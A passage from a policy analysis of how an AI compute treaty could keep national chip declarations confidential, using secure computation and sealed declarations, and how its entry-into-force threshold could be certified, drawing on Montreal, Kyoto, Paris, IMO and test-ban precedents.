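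Those two countries could deter an attack, but others may not be able to. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) discusses American demands that North Korea declare all its nuclear sites. If the talks collapsed after North Korea had done so, the United States would have a map of targets. A small state with a hostile neighbour might likewise see a list of its data centres as a list of targets.

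Governments can no longer keep much of this information secret. Epoch AI lists 99 large data centres and publishes estimates for the biggest owners, so a government gains little by hiding the location of a gigawatt campus. A government can still keep exact chip counts and the locations of smaller sites confidential.

### How a running total reveals one state's stock

Suppose the depositary publishes the ratifying states' combined share of world compute after each ratification. The world total is fixed at the reference date, so if the share rises from 12% to 87% when one state ratifies, that state holds 75%. If the world total is 20 million H100-equivalents, the state has 15 million.

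Rounding protects small states better than large ones. If the depositary rounded to the nearest 5% and the members' combined share appeared to rise from 10% to 85% when a state joined, observers could tell that the state held between 70% and 80% of the world's compute. A state with 1% would usually leave the rounded figure unchanged when it joined.

The depositary could also wait until several states had ratified before publishing a new share. Outsiders would then learn only those states' combined share. But if one state had 75% and the others had 3% between them, the combined 78% would still be a close estimate of the largest holder's share.

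Other ratifying states can estimate it even more closely, because each can subtract its own stock from the total.

### Dominance rules

Statistical offices have a similar problem when they publish totals for an industry with one very large company. Many use a dominance rule, which treats a total as unsafe to publish if the largest contributor, or the largest few, make up more than a set percentage of it. Another test, the p-percent rule, measures how closely the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest one's figure.

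In the example above, the largest state has 15 million of the ratifying states' 17.4 million units. That is 86%, so the total fails a dominance rule with a limit of 75%. If the second-largest state has 1.5 million units, it can subtract them from the total and conclude that the largest has at most 15.9 million. This is only 6% above the true figure, so the total also fails a p-percent rule that requires a gap of at least 10%.

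A statistical office would normally withhold such a total or merge it with others. Merging doesn't help much here, because bringing the largest member down to 75% of a total would mean adding at least 2.6 million units from other states, which is all the hardware in the rest of the world. Withholding the total works only if the office also withholds figures that would let readers calculate it. If it published 2.4 million for the smaller members and later 17.4 million for everyone, readers could find the withheld total by subtraction.

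Any treaty that can't take effect without the United States will have this problem. The American government may not mind much, since analysts already estimate its share at 72%. The leak matters more for a state whose compute stock is poorly known and large compared with the stocks of states that ratified earlier.

### The Montreal Protocol's secrecy rules

According to UNEP, experts preparing for the Montreal Protocol's entry into force disagreed about confidentiality at a meeting in March 1988. Some suggested that an accounting firm compile the data that countries wanted to keep confidential. Others thought each member had to report every chemical separately, and one argued that Article 12 allowed no confidentiality at all. The experts referred the question to legal experts. It wasn't urgent, because entry into force required only aggregate consumption data.

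For the October meeting, UNEP concluded that each country's percentage of world consumption was not confidential, because it showed roughly how much the country used in total but not which chemicals it used or who made them. UNEP still asked whether production figures should be confidential, and whether it mattered if a country had only one or two producers. If there are two, each can subtract its own output from the national total to learn the other's.

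The protocol's members agreed on rules in May 1989, four months after it took effect. ECOLEX's *Decision I/11* (1989), an entry in a database of environmental law, summarises the rules. Each member must report every chemical separately, but can require the secretariat to treat its data with "professional secrecy". The secretariat must combine data from several members in its reports so that nobody can identify the confidential figures. It also publishes a total for each chemical across all members.

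Other members can still see the confidential data if they apply in writing and guarantee to keep it secret. The secretariat must also make data available, in confidence, when this is necessary to settle a dispute. The protocol now has 198 members, and any of them could ask for another country's figures. Governments may accept this for refrigerants, but few defence ministries would accept it for chips. A compute treaty could limit access to the people who check the count or decide a dispute.

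Countries don't always submit enough evidence, even when promised confidentiality. In 2025 Somalia asked to raise its reported HFC consumption for 2022, part of its baseline, by 172%, but sent only a verification report as evidence. According to UNEP, the protocol's Implementation Committee found this insufficient and asked for more documents. Somalia could submit any confidential ones under decision I/11.

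Somalia still hadn't sent its figures when the committee met in July 2026. It told the secretariat that it needed security clearance from several agencies and had to consider commercial confidentiality. UNEP reports that Somalia's intelligence agency monitors imports of chemicals and certain gases and keeps the records. The secretariat had already explained how it would protect confidential data. The committee asked again and set a new deadline of 15 September 2026.

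Decision I/11 could protect the documents once the secretariat received them, but couldn't make Somalia's security agencies release them. Governments might have the same difficulty obtaining records of chips in military data centres. A compute treaty should therefore let reviewers examine such records inside the country, as the climate convention's code of practice does.

### Who sees the figures

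There are several ways to limit access, and a treaty could combine them.

| Arrangement | Who sees the detailed records | What other states learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sworn secretariat | A few international officials | What the secretariat publishes | One leak could expose every state |
| Small inspection team | Inspectors, inside the country | The national total | Other states must trust the inspectors |
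| Sealed declaration | Nobody, unless there is a dispute | The parts that the state opens | The rest remains unchecked |
| Yes-or-no answer | Depends on who calculates it | Whether the threshold has been reached | Outsiders can't check the sum |

A sworn secretariat is the simplest arrangement and close to the Montreal system. Its officials can compare declarations, ask questions and correct mistakes. But they would hold a detailed map of the world's AI hardware, which intelligence agencies would try to steal. The secretariat could reduce the damage from a theft by storing site lists separately from national totals and deleting the lists after a fixed period.

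An inspection team would work inside the country, so the site list would never leave it. Perhaps six inspectors would compare the list with the buildings and company records, then report one verified total. States would have to agree on the inspectors' nationalities. A team from several rival countries would be more credible, but a government might refuse to let a rival's citizens into a military data centre.

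Baker and colleagues describe an electronic version of this arrangement. Both sides would first make sure a small computer cluster was secure. A state could then enter detailed records, and the cluster would output only a short result. They list building such clusters among the problems researchers still have to solve.

Publishing only a yes-or-no answer hides the share from the public, but someone still has to calculate it. If the secretariat does, its officials see every figure. The cryptographic methods below would let states avoid this disclosure.

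### Sealed declarations

A state can commit to a figure while keeping it secret by publishing a hash of the file that contains it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and finding a different file with the same hash is practically impossible. If the state later releases the file, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the file hasn't changed.

To keep its national total secret, a state must add a long random number to the file that states it before hashing the file. Otherwise, if the total is a whole number below 20 million, an outsider can hash every possible number on an ordinary computer and see which one matches. In the design by Philippe and colleagues, the file also includes a random number from the other side, which proves that the state prepared the declaration after receiving that number.

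With a single hash for the whole file, the state would have to reveal everything or nothing. Philippe and colleagues instead use a Merkle tree, which lets the state reveal one site at a time. The state hashes each site's record, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, until one hash remains. With four sites, the state can reveal the fourth by showing its record, the hash of the third and the combined hash of the first two. Anyone can then recalculate the final hash without learning anything about the other three sites.

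The tree, designed for North Korea, gives every point on a map grid its own place, including points with no site. The grid has 151,200 points, about a mile apart, for an expected 100 to 200 sites. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it would give the coordinates, and North Korea would open that place in the tree to show whether it had declared the site. An inspection could wait if it had, but otherwise inspectors would have to visit.

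For AI compute, reviewers could find a suspicious building on a satellite image and ask the state whether its sealed declaration lists that building. They could also choose sites from the declaration at random. Suppose a state lists 50 sites, five of which don't exist. If reviewers open ten random entries and visit those sites, they have a 69% chance of finding at least one invented site, while the other 40 entries stay secret.

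A sealed list doesn't show that its entries add up to the total the state has declared. The state could show this with a zero-knowledge proof. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, defines this as a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The state would prove that its hidden entries add up to, say, 400,000 and that each uses the treaty's conversion weights.

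*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) combines sealed records with such proofs. Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of sealed entries that its owner extends whenever the warhead moves or changes status. Each entry comes with a proof that the change obeys the treaty. The system combines American and Russian hash functions, so it remains secure as long as either one does. Their team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023, but that is still far from use by two rival governments.

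### Adding figures that nobody sees

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result, most simply a sum, from their private figures without revealing those figures to one another.

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and three ratifying states have 70, 20 and 5. Each state splits its stock into three numbers, called shares, and sends one to each of three servers. The arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 counts. The first state picks 33 and 90 at random, then chooses 48 as the third share because 33 + 90 + 48 = 171, and 171 − 101 = 70.

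| | Stock | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 70 | 33 | 90 | 48 |
| State B | 20 | 55 | 12 | 54 |
| State C | 5 | 80 | 9 | 17 |
| Sum modulo 101 | 95 | 67 | 10 | 18 |

Each server adds the shares it has received. The servers then publish 67, 10 and 18, which add up to 95, the states' combined stock.

Server 1 receives only the number 33 from State A. Any stock from 0 to 100 is still possible, because the other two shares could be anything. Combining the shares from servers 1 and 2 doesn't reveal the stock either. Combining all three does, so the servers should be run by people who are unlikely to collude with each other. The ratifying states could choose one operator, the states outside the treaty another, and both sides could agree on the third.

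The modulus must be larger than the largest possible total. With a modulus of 101 and a world total of 100, the sum can't reach 101 and start again from zero. A real count in H100-equivalents could use a modulus above 100 million.

Danish farmers used a similar system with three servers in January 2008 to trade contracts for growing sugar beet. They didn't want Danisco, the only company that bought their beet, to learn about their costs from their bids. Danisco ran one server, the growers' association ran another and a research project ran the third. Together the servers calculated the market price without revealing individual bids. Perry and Zhukov give a larger example, the cryptocurrency Zcash, which uses related methods to verify payments without showing their details.

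In a treaty count, the servers cannot check how many chips a country actually has. Neither of these cases has that problem, because a bid is whatever the farmer chooses to offer, and Zcash checks payments against its own records.

### Revealing only the comparison

Publishing the sum of 95 would reveal too much, which is the problem dominance rules are meant to prevent. State B could subtract its own 20 units and learn that the other two states have 75 between them. If it also knew that State C's stock was small, it could estimate State A's stock closely.

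The servers should therefore keep 67, 10 and 18 secret and continue the calculation. With a threshold of 60%, they only need to compute whether the hidden sum is at least 60. Comparing hidden numbers takes more messages between the servers than adding them, because the servers have to work through the digits. The extra messages would hardly matter with about 200 national figures.

The result can still leak information if the servers run the test too often. Suppose a state could change its own figure before each run. With a threshold of 12 million units, it could report 6 million first, then a higher or lower number depending on the result. After ten runs, it would know the other states' combined stock to within about 12,000 units. The treaty should therefore require each state to seal its figure in advance, and allow the test only on fixed dates.

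A single yes-or-no answer also reveals information about a state's compute. If the answer changes from no to yes when one state ratifies, and analysts think the earlier members had about 12%, they can conclude that the new member has at least about 48%. No method can prevent this, because the date the treaty takes effect has to be public.

The recount rule suggested earlier would require a third possible answer, so the servers would report whether the share was below 56%, between 56% and 64%, or above 64%. Their calculation would also have to include the secretariat's estimates for states that hadn't ratified, unless the secretariat took the world total from chip sales.

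Secure computation also doesn't produce a proof that an outsider can check later, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out. A state that joined the following year would have to trust that the three servers had followed the rules. The survey describes a newer method in which several parties jointly produce one zero-knowledge proof while each keeps its own data secret. This could give every state a short file to check, though it wouldn't show that the original figures were true.

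### What recent work on AI verification adds

Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns how companies use their chips, which is a harder problem than counting them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes an earlier proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, who considered zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient at the scale of AI training and suggested running the checks on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. A treaty count involves far less data, so zero-knowledge proofs should be efficient enough for it.

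Security might be an obstacle to counting compute while keeping national figures confidential. Cloud companies already sell services in which a chip proves what software it is running. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds a substantial but narrowing gap between these services and a system that could withstand attacks by a government with physical access to the chips. A government that hosts the servers used for the count would have such access.

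*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the data passing between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors can later check the operator's declarations. The paper does not address undeclared hardware. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden clusters as a separate task from checking declared ones. Cryptography can help inspectors check a declared data centre, but finding a secret one still takes satellite images, trade records, informants or intelligence.

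### Secrecy and false figures

The main objection to a secret count is that it would protect states that lie. If State C enters 9 instead of 5, the three servers will include the false figure and get a total of 99. Nobody can compare State C's figure with an outside estimate, because nobody sees it.

The calculation could include some of the earlier checks. The secretariat could enter its outside estimate for each state, and the servers could output only the names of states whose declarations differ from it by more than 100,000 units. Reviewers would then visit those states. This would preserve the suggested rule for choosing between declarations and outside estimates, but would reveal that those states' figures were far from the public estimates.

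Sealing a declaration with a published hash prevents a state from changing it later. Suppose a state declares 2 million units, and auditors later ask to see its records. The state can't write a new list to match what the auditors have found, because the list it gives them must match the hash. But the hash doesn't show whether the original list was true.

Perry and Zhukov rely on the databases that the American and Russian governments already use to manage their warheads. They argue these are probably accurate, because mistakes could lead to lost weapons and foreign intelligence could expose a second, false database. Cloud companies likewise need accurate inventories to run their data centres and prepare their accounts. A government that wanted to mislead other states could still leave out an entire site or send an altered copy.

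Digital signatures would make altered copies easier to detect. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) studies calculations that depend on outside sources, such as a physical experiment or the web. It proves that, in a standard theoretical model, zero-knowledge proofs can't cover all such calculations, but they can if the source signs each answer with a code that nobody can forge.

For a compute treaty, chipmakers could sign a record of every accelerator they deliver. A state could then prove that its total came from these records without revealing them. To add 100,000 fictitious chips to its total, it would need the chipmaker's help or a stolen signing key. The servers could also compare hidden serial numbers to find chips that two states had both declared.

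Nvidia's signature shows that the company made and delivered a chip, but not that the chip was still in the country and able to run on the reference date. Older chips may have no signed records, and the United States might not trust Huawei's signatures. Signatures also don't prevent a state from leaving chips out. A ratifying state that wanted to block the treaty could enter only half of its records, and a state outside the treaty would enter none.

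Later audits can find some of these errors, but they work mainly as a deterrent because they come too late to stop the treaty from taking effect on the basis of a false figure. Reviewers should therefore check the largest declarations before the calculation and leave only the smaller ones for later audits.

### Why governments may reject a secret count

A government that becomes bound by the treaty will want to know that the threshold was reached. In October 1988, UNEP gave government experts a percentage for every country, so each government could check its own figure and question the others. With a secret count, a minister could tell parliament only that three servers had reported that the threshold was met. A government that disliked the result could claim that someone had manipulated it, and the secretariat couldn't publish the figures to disprove this.

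Publishing the data also helps people find honest mistakes. Readers can see that the TRG ranking includes planned data centres because Epoch AI publishes the entries behind the totals. If a secretariat made the same mistake in a confidential file, only its staff or the reviewers could notice.

The best arrangement would probably be to publish national totals and keep site lists secret. States could combine military and civilian hardware in the total and round it, perhaps to the nearest 10,000 units. A small inspection team would see the details. Secure computation would be worth its disadvantages only if a state refused to ratify without it and the treaty needed that state's hardware to enter into force. In that case, the other states should insist that inspectors verify that state's figure first.

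Confidentiality could also expire after a set time. UNEP asked in 1988 whether it should, and the case for this is stronger for chips. If the world's stock kept doubling every nine months, it would be 16 times as large after three years, and an old national total would be a poor guide to a country's current strength. States could agree to open their sealed totals at that point. Site locations would need longer protection, because a data centre can stay in use long after its owner has replaced the chips.

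## Certifying that the threshold has been reached

Whether the national figures are public or secret, someone has to state officially that the ratifying states' share of world compute has reached the threshold. That statement starts the countdown to the treaty's entry into force. For most treaties, the depositary makes the statement after counting the instruments that states have deposited. To announce that share, the depositary would have to rely on figures that governments may dispute.

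### What a depositary can decide

Articles 76 and 77 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties set out the depositary's duties. The United Nations handbook *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003) reprints both. Article 76 requires the depositary to act impartially, even when a state disputes how the depositary is doing its job. The tasks in Article 77 are mostly clerical. In such a dispute, the depositary refers the question to the signatory and ratifying states, or to the competent body of the international organisation concerned.

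The UN Secretary-General, who is depositary for more than 500 treaties, sometimes has to check more than the number of instruments deposited. The United Nations' *Summary of Practice of the Secretary-General as Depositary of Multilateral Treaties* (1999) describes several cases. To enter into force, a 1984 protocol on paying for air-pollution monitoring in Europe needed ratifications from states whose combined share of the UN budget exceeded 40%, and the UN had already fixed each state's share. The convention that created the body now called the IMO required 21 states, seven of them with at least 1 million gross tons of shipping each. The Secretary-General had tonnage data, but before announcing entry into force he told the chairman of the organisation's preparatory committee his plan, and the chairman confirmed the figures. For the Montreal Protocol, he waited for confirmation that the ratifying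 states accounted for more than two-thirds of consumption. That confirmation rested partly on UNEP's 1988 estimates.

In all three cases the Secretary-General compared a figure from another source with the treaty's requirement. His practice on reservations shows why he would try to avoid choosing between rival figures. A reservation is a statement by which a state excludes or changes the effect of a provision for itself. When other states objected to a reservation, it was unclear whether the ratification that came with it should count towards entry into force. The Secretary-General used to wait 90 days, then announce entry into force if no ratifying state had objected to counting that ratification. According to the United Nations, no state ever did, and the wait delayed the paperwork. The Convention on the High Seas took effect on 30 September 1962, but the UN didn't register it until 1 January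 1963. UN lawyers also concluded that delaying an announcement implied as much of a judgement as making it. The Secretary-General now counts every instrument he has accepted, even if other states object to its reservations.

The depositary has no neutral rule to apply when an estimate is contested. If the interim secretariat calculated a share of 61% and outside analysts calculated 58%, the depositary would be accepting the secretariat's figure if it announced that a 60% threshold had been reached, and acting on the analysts' figure if it waited.

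The Secretary-General could ask the UN General Assembly for guidance on a legal problem that the parties can't settle, and the Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. Both steps would probably take longer than the 12 months that the compute figures would remain valid. The United Nations also discourages negotiators from giving the Secretary-General new duties that don't fit the depositary's role.

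Drafters can avoid the problem by making a certificate the legal condition for entry into force. The treaty could take effect on the thirtieth day after the depositary receives a certificate, signed by a named body, stating that the ratifying states hold at least 60% of world compute. The depositary would check only the signature and the date. The named body would have to judge the compute figures, and how hard that is would depend on their source.

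### Tables made for the purpose: Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol could enter into force only after 55 members of the UNFCCC had ratified it. These had to include enough of the developed countries listed in the convention's Annex I to account for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Article 25 defined those emissions as the amounts the countries had reported on or before the day governments adopted the protocol, so later corrections couldn't change any country's share.

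The UNFCCC printed a table of these emissions in its report on the Kyoto conference. UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol*, a booklet with the treaty text, notes that the table isn't part of the protocol. The UNFCCC then listed each country's percentage beside its ratification date, such as 3.1% for Italy and 0.5% for Hungary. India's entry has no percentage because only Annex I emissions counted towards the 55%.

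Because the table was fixed, anyone could work out whose ratification was needed. The United States, with about 36% of the total, withdrew its support in 2001, and without Russia's 17% the remaining countries could reach only 47%. Russia deposited its instrument on 18 November 2004, and UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* reported that this took the total past the 55% threshold. The protocol entered into force 90 days later, on 16 February 2005. The fixed figures gave Russia a strong bargaining position, but they meant that nobody had to decide in 2004 how much Russia had really emitted in 1990.

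The Paris Agreement required 55 parties that accounted for "at least an estimated 55 per cent" of global greenhouse gas emissions. Governments asked the UNFCCC secretariat for a table when they adopted the agreement on 12 December 2015. The secretariat used the latest figure that each state had communicated by that day, however old it was. These entries come from UNFCCC's *Information provided in accordance with paragraph 104 of decision 1/CP.21*:

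| State | Emissions (million tonnes of CO2 equivalent) | Share | Year of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 7,466 | 20.09% | 2005 |
| United States | 6,650 | 17.89% | 2013 |
| India | 1,524 | 4.10% | 2000 |
| Sierra Leone | 365 | 0.98% | 2000 |
| Spain | 322 | 0.87% | 2013 |
| Iceland | 4.7 | 0.01% | 2013 |
| Niue | 4.4 | 0.01% | 1994 |
| Somalia | No figure | No figure | – |

The figures in the full table are for years ranging from 1990 to 2013. Brunei, Equatorial Guinea, Libya, Somalia and South Sudan have no figure and add nothing to the total. Sierra Leone is listed with higher emissions than Spain, which is almost certainly a mistake. The entry for Niue is probably also a mistake, because the Pacific island has fewer than 2,000 people but nearly the same listed emissions as Iceland. The secretariat left out emissions from land use because many states hadn't reported them and the rest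 had used different methods. It warns in a note that the total is not an accurate estimate of global emissions and serves only to decide when the agreement takes effect.

The odd entries for small states hardly mattered. Removing Sierra Leone altogether would have changed the ratifying states' share by no more than 0.6 percentage points. China's old figure could have mattered much more. If its emissions had grown by half since 2005, correcting the figure would have raised its share from 20% to 27%. Because China had ratified, the correction would also have raised the ratifying states' final share from 58.8% to 62.6%. If a group without China had held the same 58.8%, the correction would have lowered that group's share to 53.5%, below the threshold.

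By 21 September 2016, 60 parties with 47.76% of emissions had joined the Paris Agreement, according to IISD's *31 Countries Join Paris Agreement at UN High-Level Event* (2016). The decisive deposits came on 5 October from Bolivia, Canada, Nepal, the European Union and seven of its member states, including France and Germany, according to the United Nations' *Note to correspondents in response to questions about the deposit of instruments* (2016). IISD (2016) put the new total at 74 parties and 58.82% of emissions.

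The UNFCCC's table makes it possible to check that figure:

| Step on 5 October 2016 | Change | Ratifying states' share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the day's deposits | – | 52.11% |
| Bolivia, Canada and Nepal | +2.14 points | 54.25% |
| Seven EU member states | +4.57 points | 58.82% |
| The European Union itself | 0 | 58.82% |

Without the seven member states, the share would have stayed just below the threshold. The EU's own ratification added nothing to it, as the table's footnote on the EU requires. If the secretariat had counted all EU members' emissions because the EU had joined, the share would have been about 66%.

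News reports that day differed slightly. NDTV (2016), citing the UNFCCC, reported 72 countries and more than 56%. Leaving out Canada alone gives 56.9%, so the UNFCCC probably made that count before the last deposits arrived.

The UNFCCC's head, Patricia Espinosa, welcomed the result the same day in a statement that relied on the secretariat's online tracker, UNFCCC's *Landmark Climate Change Agreement to Enter into Force* (2016). The legal announcement was the depositary's notice, the United Nations' *Paris Agreement, Paris, 12 December 2015, Entry into Force* (2016), which states that the conditions "were met" on 5 October and that the agreement would take effect on 4 November. It quotes the 55% requirement but doesn't give the ratifying states' actual share or mention the table. The Secretary-General uses the same wording for treaties that need only a set number of states to join, such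 as a convention on ship sales, which met its conditions in August 2025 (United Nations (2025)). A compute treaty that published only a yes-or-no answer could therefore use an ordinary depositary notice.

Nobody certified that the Paris figures were right. The process worked because governments had agreed on the table of figures before they knew which ratifications would be decisive, and because the final share was almost four percentage points above the threshold.

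A compute treaty could use a fixed table, as the Paris Agreement did, but all the figures in it would have to be for the same date. China's and the United States' emissions figures in the Paris table were eight years apart, and with a compute stock that doubles every nine months, a figure is badly out of date after one year. For the same reason, the table couldn't be fixed on the day of adoption. Paris took just under ten months to reach its threshold, and in that time the world's compute stock would have more than doubled, so the table would have covered less than half of it. Kyoto took nearly seven years. The secretariat would have to compile the table for a reference date after adoption, and compile a new one if that table expired.

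### Live data from a contractor: ballast water

The Ballast Water Management Convention aims to stop ships from spreading species in the water they carry for stability. It was to enter into force 12 months after ratification by 30 states whose merchant fleets together made up at least 35% of the world's gross tonnage. The fleet data used to calculate that share changed while states were ratifying.

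The IMO, its depositary, got the tonnage from IHS Maritime & Trade, a commercial data company now part of S&P Global. The IMO's *Entry into force still unconfirmed* (2015) explains that the company normally delivered figures twice a year. The 31 December figures were used for treaties, and the 30 June figures determined how much each IMO member paid towards the budget. States had until 31 October to confirm the June figures, but the budget deadlines were so tight that some of these figures went to the IMO unverified.

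In November 2015, Morocco, Indonesia and Ghana ratified, bringing the number of states to 47. ABS, an American organisation that inspects and classifies ships, put the 47 states' combined share at 34.07% on the 2014 data (ABS 2015). On the newer budget figures, which the IMO released on 16 December, the states appeared to have just passed 35%. Industry sources told Seatrade Maritime News (2015) that the margin might be as small as 0.02% to 0.03%. The IMO's Secretary-General, Koji Sekimizu, asked for a complete verification of the tonnage at the time of the three deposits.

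| Basis of the calculation | Ratifying states' share |
|---|---|
| 2014 data | 34.07% |
| Budget data for 2015, partly unverified | Just over 35% |
| Upper limit during the recount | 34.56% |
| Verified data for 31 December 2015 | 34.35% |
| After Finland joined on 8 September 2016 | 35.1441% |

The upper limit on the tonnage showed that the threshold had not been reached, even before the recount had finished. The IMO announced in *Insufficient tonnage to trigger entry into force despite recent ratifications* that the November ratifications had fallen short and that checking would continue for up to three more weeks. ECO Magazine's *IMO* reported the final figure of 34.35%.

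The verified share was almost 0.7 percentage points below the level that had seemed to bring the convention into force. Part of that difference may reflect real changes in tonnage, since the IMO knew some states had gained tonnage after June and others had lost it. Merchant ships are much easier to count than AI chips, because each has a registered flag and a measured tonnage. The estimated compute share in the previous examples had a standard error of 4 percentage points.

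During the recount, shipowners didn't know when they would have to comply. The entry-into-force clause, which ABS quotes, starts the 12-month waiting period when enough states have ratified and doesn't mention recounts. The IMO said that if the tonnage proved sufficient, the convention would take effect on 24 November 2016, a year after Indonesia's deposit. ABS wasn't sure that this date would still apply after the investigation. A compute treaty can prevent such doubts by starting the waiting period at certification rather than at the last ratification.

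Finland's accession took the share past the threshold, as IMO (2016) reported, and the convention entered into force on 8 September 2017. The margin was only 0.14 points, about a fifth of the size of the correction the previous winter. The IMO had just had the fleet data verified, so the narrow margin doesn't mean the result was wrong. But the four decimal places in the IMO's figure don't indicate how accurate the fleet data were.

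Live data would cause more trouble for compute. If ratifying states held 12.2 million of 20 million H100-equivalents, their share would be 61%. If other states then received another million, which could happen within two months at recent growth rates, that share would fall to 58%. The last state's ratification could then no longer be enough to reach the threshold. Counting every stock as of the reference date, as suggested earlier, avoids this.

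The IMO's Cape Town Agreement of 2012, which sets safety rules for fishing vessels, bases entry into force on a fixed number of vessels instead of a share of the world fleet. At least 22 states must join, and together they must have at least 3,600 fishing vessels that are 24 metres or longer and operate on the high seas. The depositary therefore doesn't have to estimate the world fleet, but it still needs national counts, and it is harder to establish from a register where a vessel operates than how long it is. Dozens of states promised in 2019 to bring the agreement into force by October 2022, but they missed that date. A compute treaty with a fixed number of H100-equivalents would be simpler to certify than one with a share, though that number would soon be a much smaller share of the world's stock.

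### A closed list: the nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect 180 days after all 44 states named in its Annex 2 have deposited their instruments of ratification. According to the United Nations, these are the states that formally took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, and had nuclear power or research reactors in the International Atomic Energy Agency's data. Negotiators used that data once, to draw up the list, so the depositary only has to check which listed states have ratified and doesn't need to measure anything when they do.

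The drawback is that each of the 44 states has a veto. The treaty has still not entered into force. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed. The number of ratifications can also fall, as it did when Russia withdrew its own in 2023. The states that have ratified may hold conferences on how to speed up ratification, but the treaty doesn't let them waive the requirement that all 44 ratify.

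Negotiators of a compute treaty could likewise name the largest holders of AI chips in an annex. The main advantage is that certification would be purely clerical, but an error in the source would become permanent. If they had drawn the list from the TRG ranking of 2025, the United Arab Emirates would have been second, mainly because of chips that nobody had installed. A list would also miss states that built large data centres later. The secretariat could make certification just as simple, without giving any state a veto, by fixing a table of national stocks before the decisive ratification. Certification would then only require adding up the stocks of the states that had ratified.

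### Who should certify

The treaty's own bodies, such as its conference of parties, won't exist yet, so the negotiating conference would have to name a certifying body in advance.

| Certifying body | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General | Governments already accept his notices | He has no expertise in chips and avoids ruling on disputes |
| Interim secretariat | It knows the data best | It would be approving its own work |
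| Preparatory commission of governments | It has political authority | Its members have an interest in the result |
| Expert panel | It can be independent of governments and of the secretariat | Its authority depends entirely on the treaty |
| Vote of the ratifying states | No group of states is bound against its will | The vote reopens the decision to ratify |

A vote of the ratifying states has several precedents. The constitution of the UN Industrial Development Organization took effect only when at least 80 ratifying states had consulted one another, agreed to bring it into force, and notified the depositary of their agreement. The statutes of an international biotechnology centre required 24 states, including the host country, to satisfy themselves that there was enough money and then notify the depositary. The United Nations points out that the 24 states' notification also brought the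 statutes into force for ratifying states that hadn't joined in it, whereas the constitution bound each state only after that state had sent its own notification.

Commodity agreements let governments proceed without reaching the threshold. The 2001 International Cocoa Agreement required countries with 80% of the exports and 60% of the imports listed in its annexes to join before it took effect. If they hadn't joined by a set date, the governments that had could meet and bring the agreement into force among themselves. They did so in London in June 2003, with effect from 1 October. The United Nations notes that five of the six cocoa agreements since 1972 never fully met their conditions for entry into force.

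The case for a vote is that a wrong certificate would mainly harm the ratifying states. A state that hasn't ratified isn't bound whatever the share is, although the treaty might still affect its trade. But a vote would weaken the threshold's main purpose. Governments ratify early because they know the treaty will bind them automatically once enough others have joined. If they could vote again at that point, each large holder of chips could demand new concessions. States that wanted the treaty could also vote to accept a weak estimate. A vote to waive the threshold would be more honest, and negotiators could provide for one.

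A preparatory commission would normally include states that had signed but not ratified, and some of them might now oppose the treaty. If the commission decided by consensus, any of them could block the certificate. The IMO's precursor avoided this problem because the chairman of its preparatory committee alone confirmed the tonnage. Governments would be less likely to trust one person to confirm China's or the United States' AI compute.

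A small expert panel therefore seems the best choice, with the interim secretariat doing the calculation and the depositary announcing the result. Before the reference date, negotiators could appoint seven panelists and several substitutes, drawn from both countries likely to join and countries likely to stay out. The panel would decide by simple majority whether the secretariat had followed the counting rules, whether it had answered the objections, and whether the share had reached the threshold. With seven votes and no abstentions, the panel couldn't tie. If the panel missed its deadline, the secretariat's result should stand, because otherwise a few panelists could block the treaty by staying away.

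By ratifying, each state, including any major power, would agree to let seven experts determine when the treaty binds it. The panel could apply only the rules in the treaty. If the UN Secretary-General is to be the depositary, a 2001 UN rule for treaties drafted within the organisation would require his lawyers to see the draft clauses before negotiators finalise them. The lawyers could confirm that the certificate leaves him with nothing to judge.

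### From deposit to notice

The schedule below uses invented dates and the deadlines suggested in earlier sections. The threshold is 60%, a share between 56% and 64% leads to one recount, and the figures expire 12 months after the reference date.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2028 | Reference date |
| 31 January 2029 | The secretariat sends default estimates to states that have declared nothing |
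| 31 March | States' final declarations are due |
| 30 April | Replies to the default estimates are due |
| 31 July | Reviews end, and the secretariat issues a provisional table |
| 30 August | Last day for objections |
| 30 September | The panel rules on the objections and fixes the table |
| 15 October | A new ratification takes the share from 52% to 61% |
| 14 December | The recount ends |
| 21 December | The panel signs the certificate, and the depositary notifies all states |
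| 20 January 2030 | The treaty enters into force |

In this example, the ratifying states hold 10.4 million of 20 million H100-equivalents until October, when a state with 1.8 million joins. Their total rises to 12.2 million, or 61%. The recount shows that one ratifying state counted 100,000 twice. Correcting the error leaves 12.1 million of 19.9 million, or 60.8%, and the panel certifies the result on the best estimate. If the new member had taken the share to 65%, the panel could have signed without a recount by 22 October, and the treaty would have taken effect on 21 November.

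The wording of the waiting period affects the date of entry into force. In UN practice, the count for "the thirtieth day after" an event starts the following day, so a certificate dated 21 December brings the treaty into force on 20 January. "Three months after" runs to the same day of the month, or to the last day if the month is too short, so a certificate dated 30 November brings it into force on 28 February, or 29 February in a leap year. A period in days is less likely to cause confusion than one in months.

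A ratification after 25 October would leave too little time for a 60-day recount and a week for the panel before the figures expired on 31 December. The treaty should allow a recount to finish once it has begun. Otherwise, a state could deliberately ratify too late, or opponents could try to delay the work by a few days.

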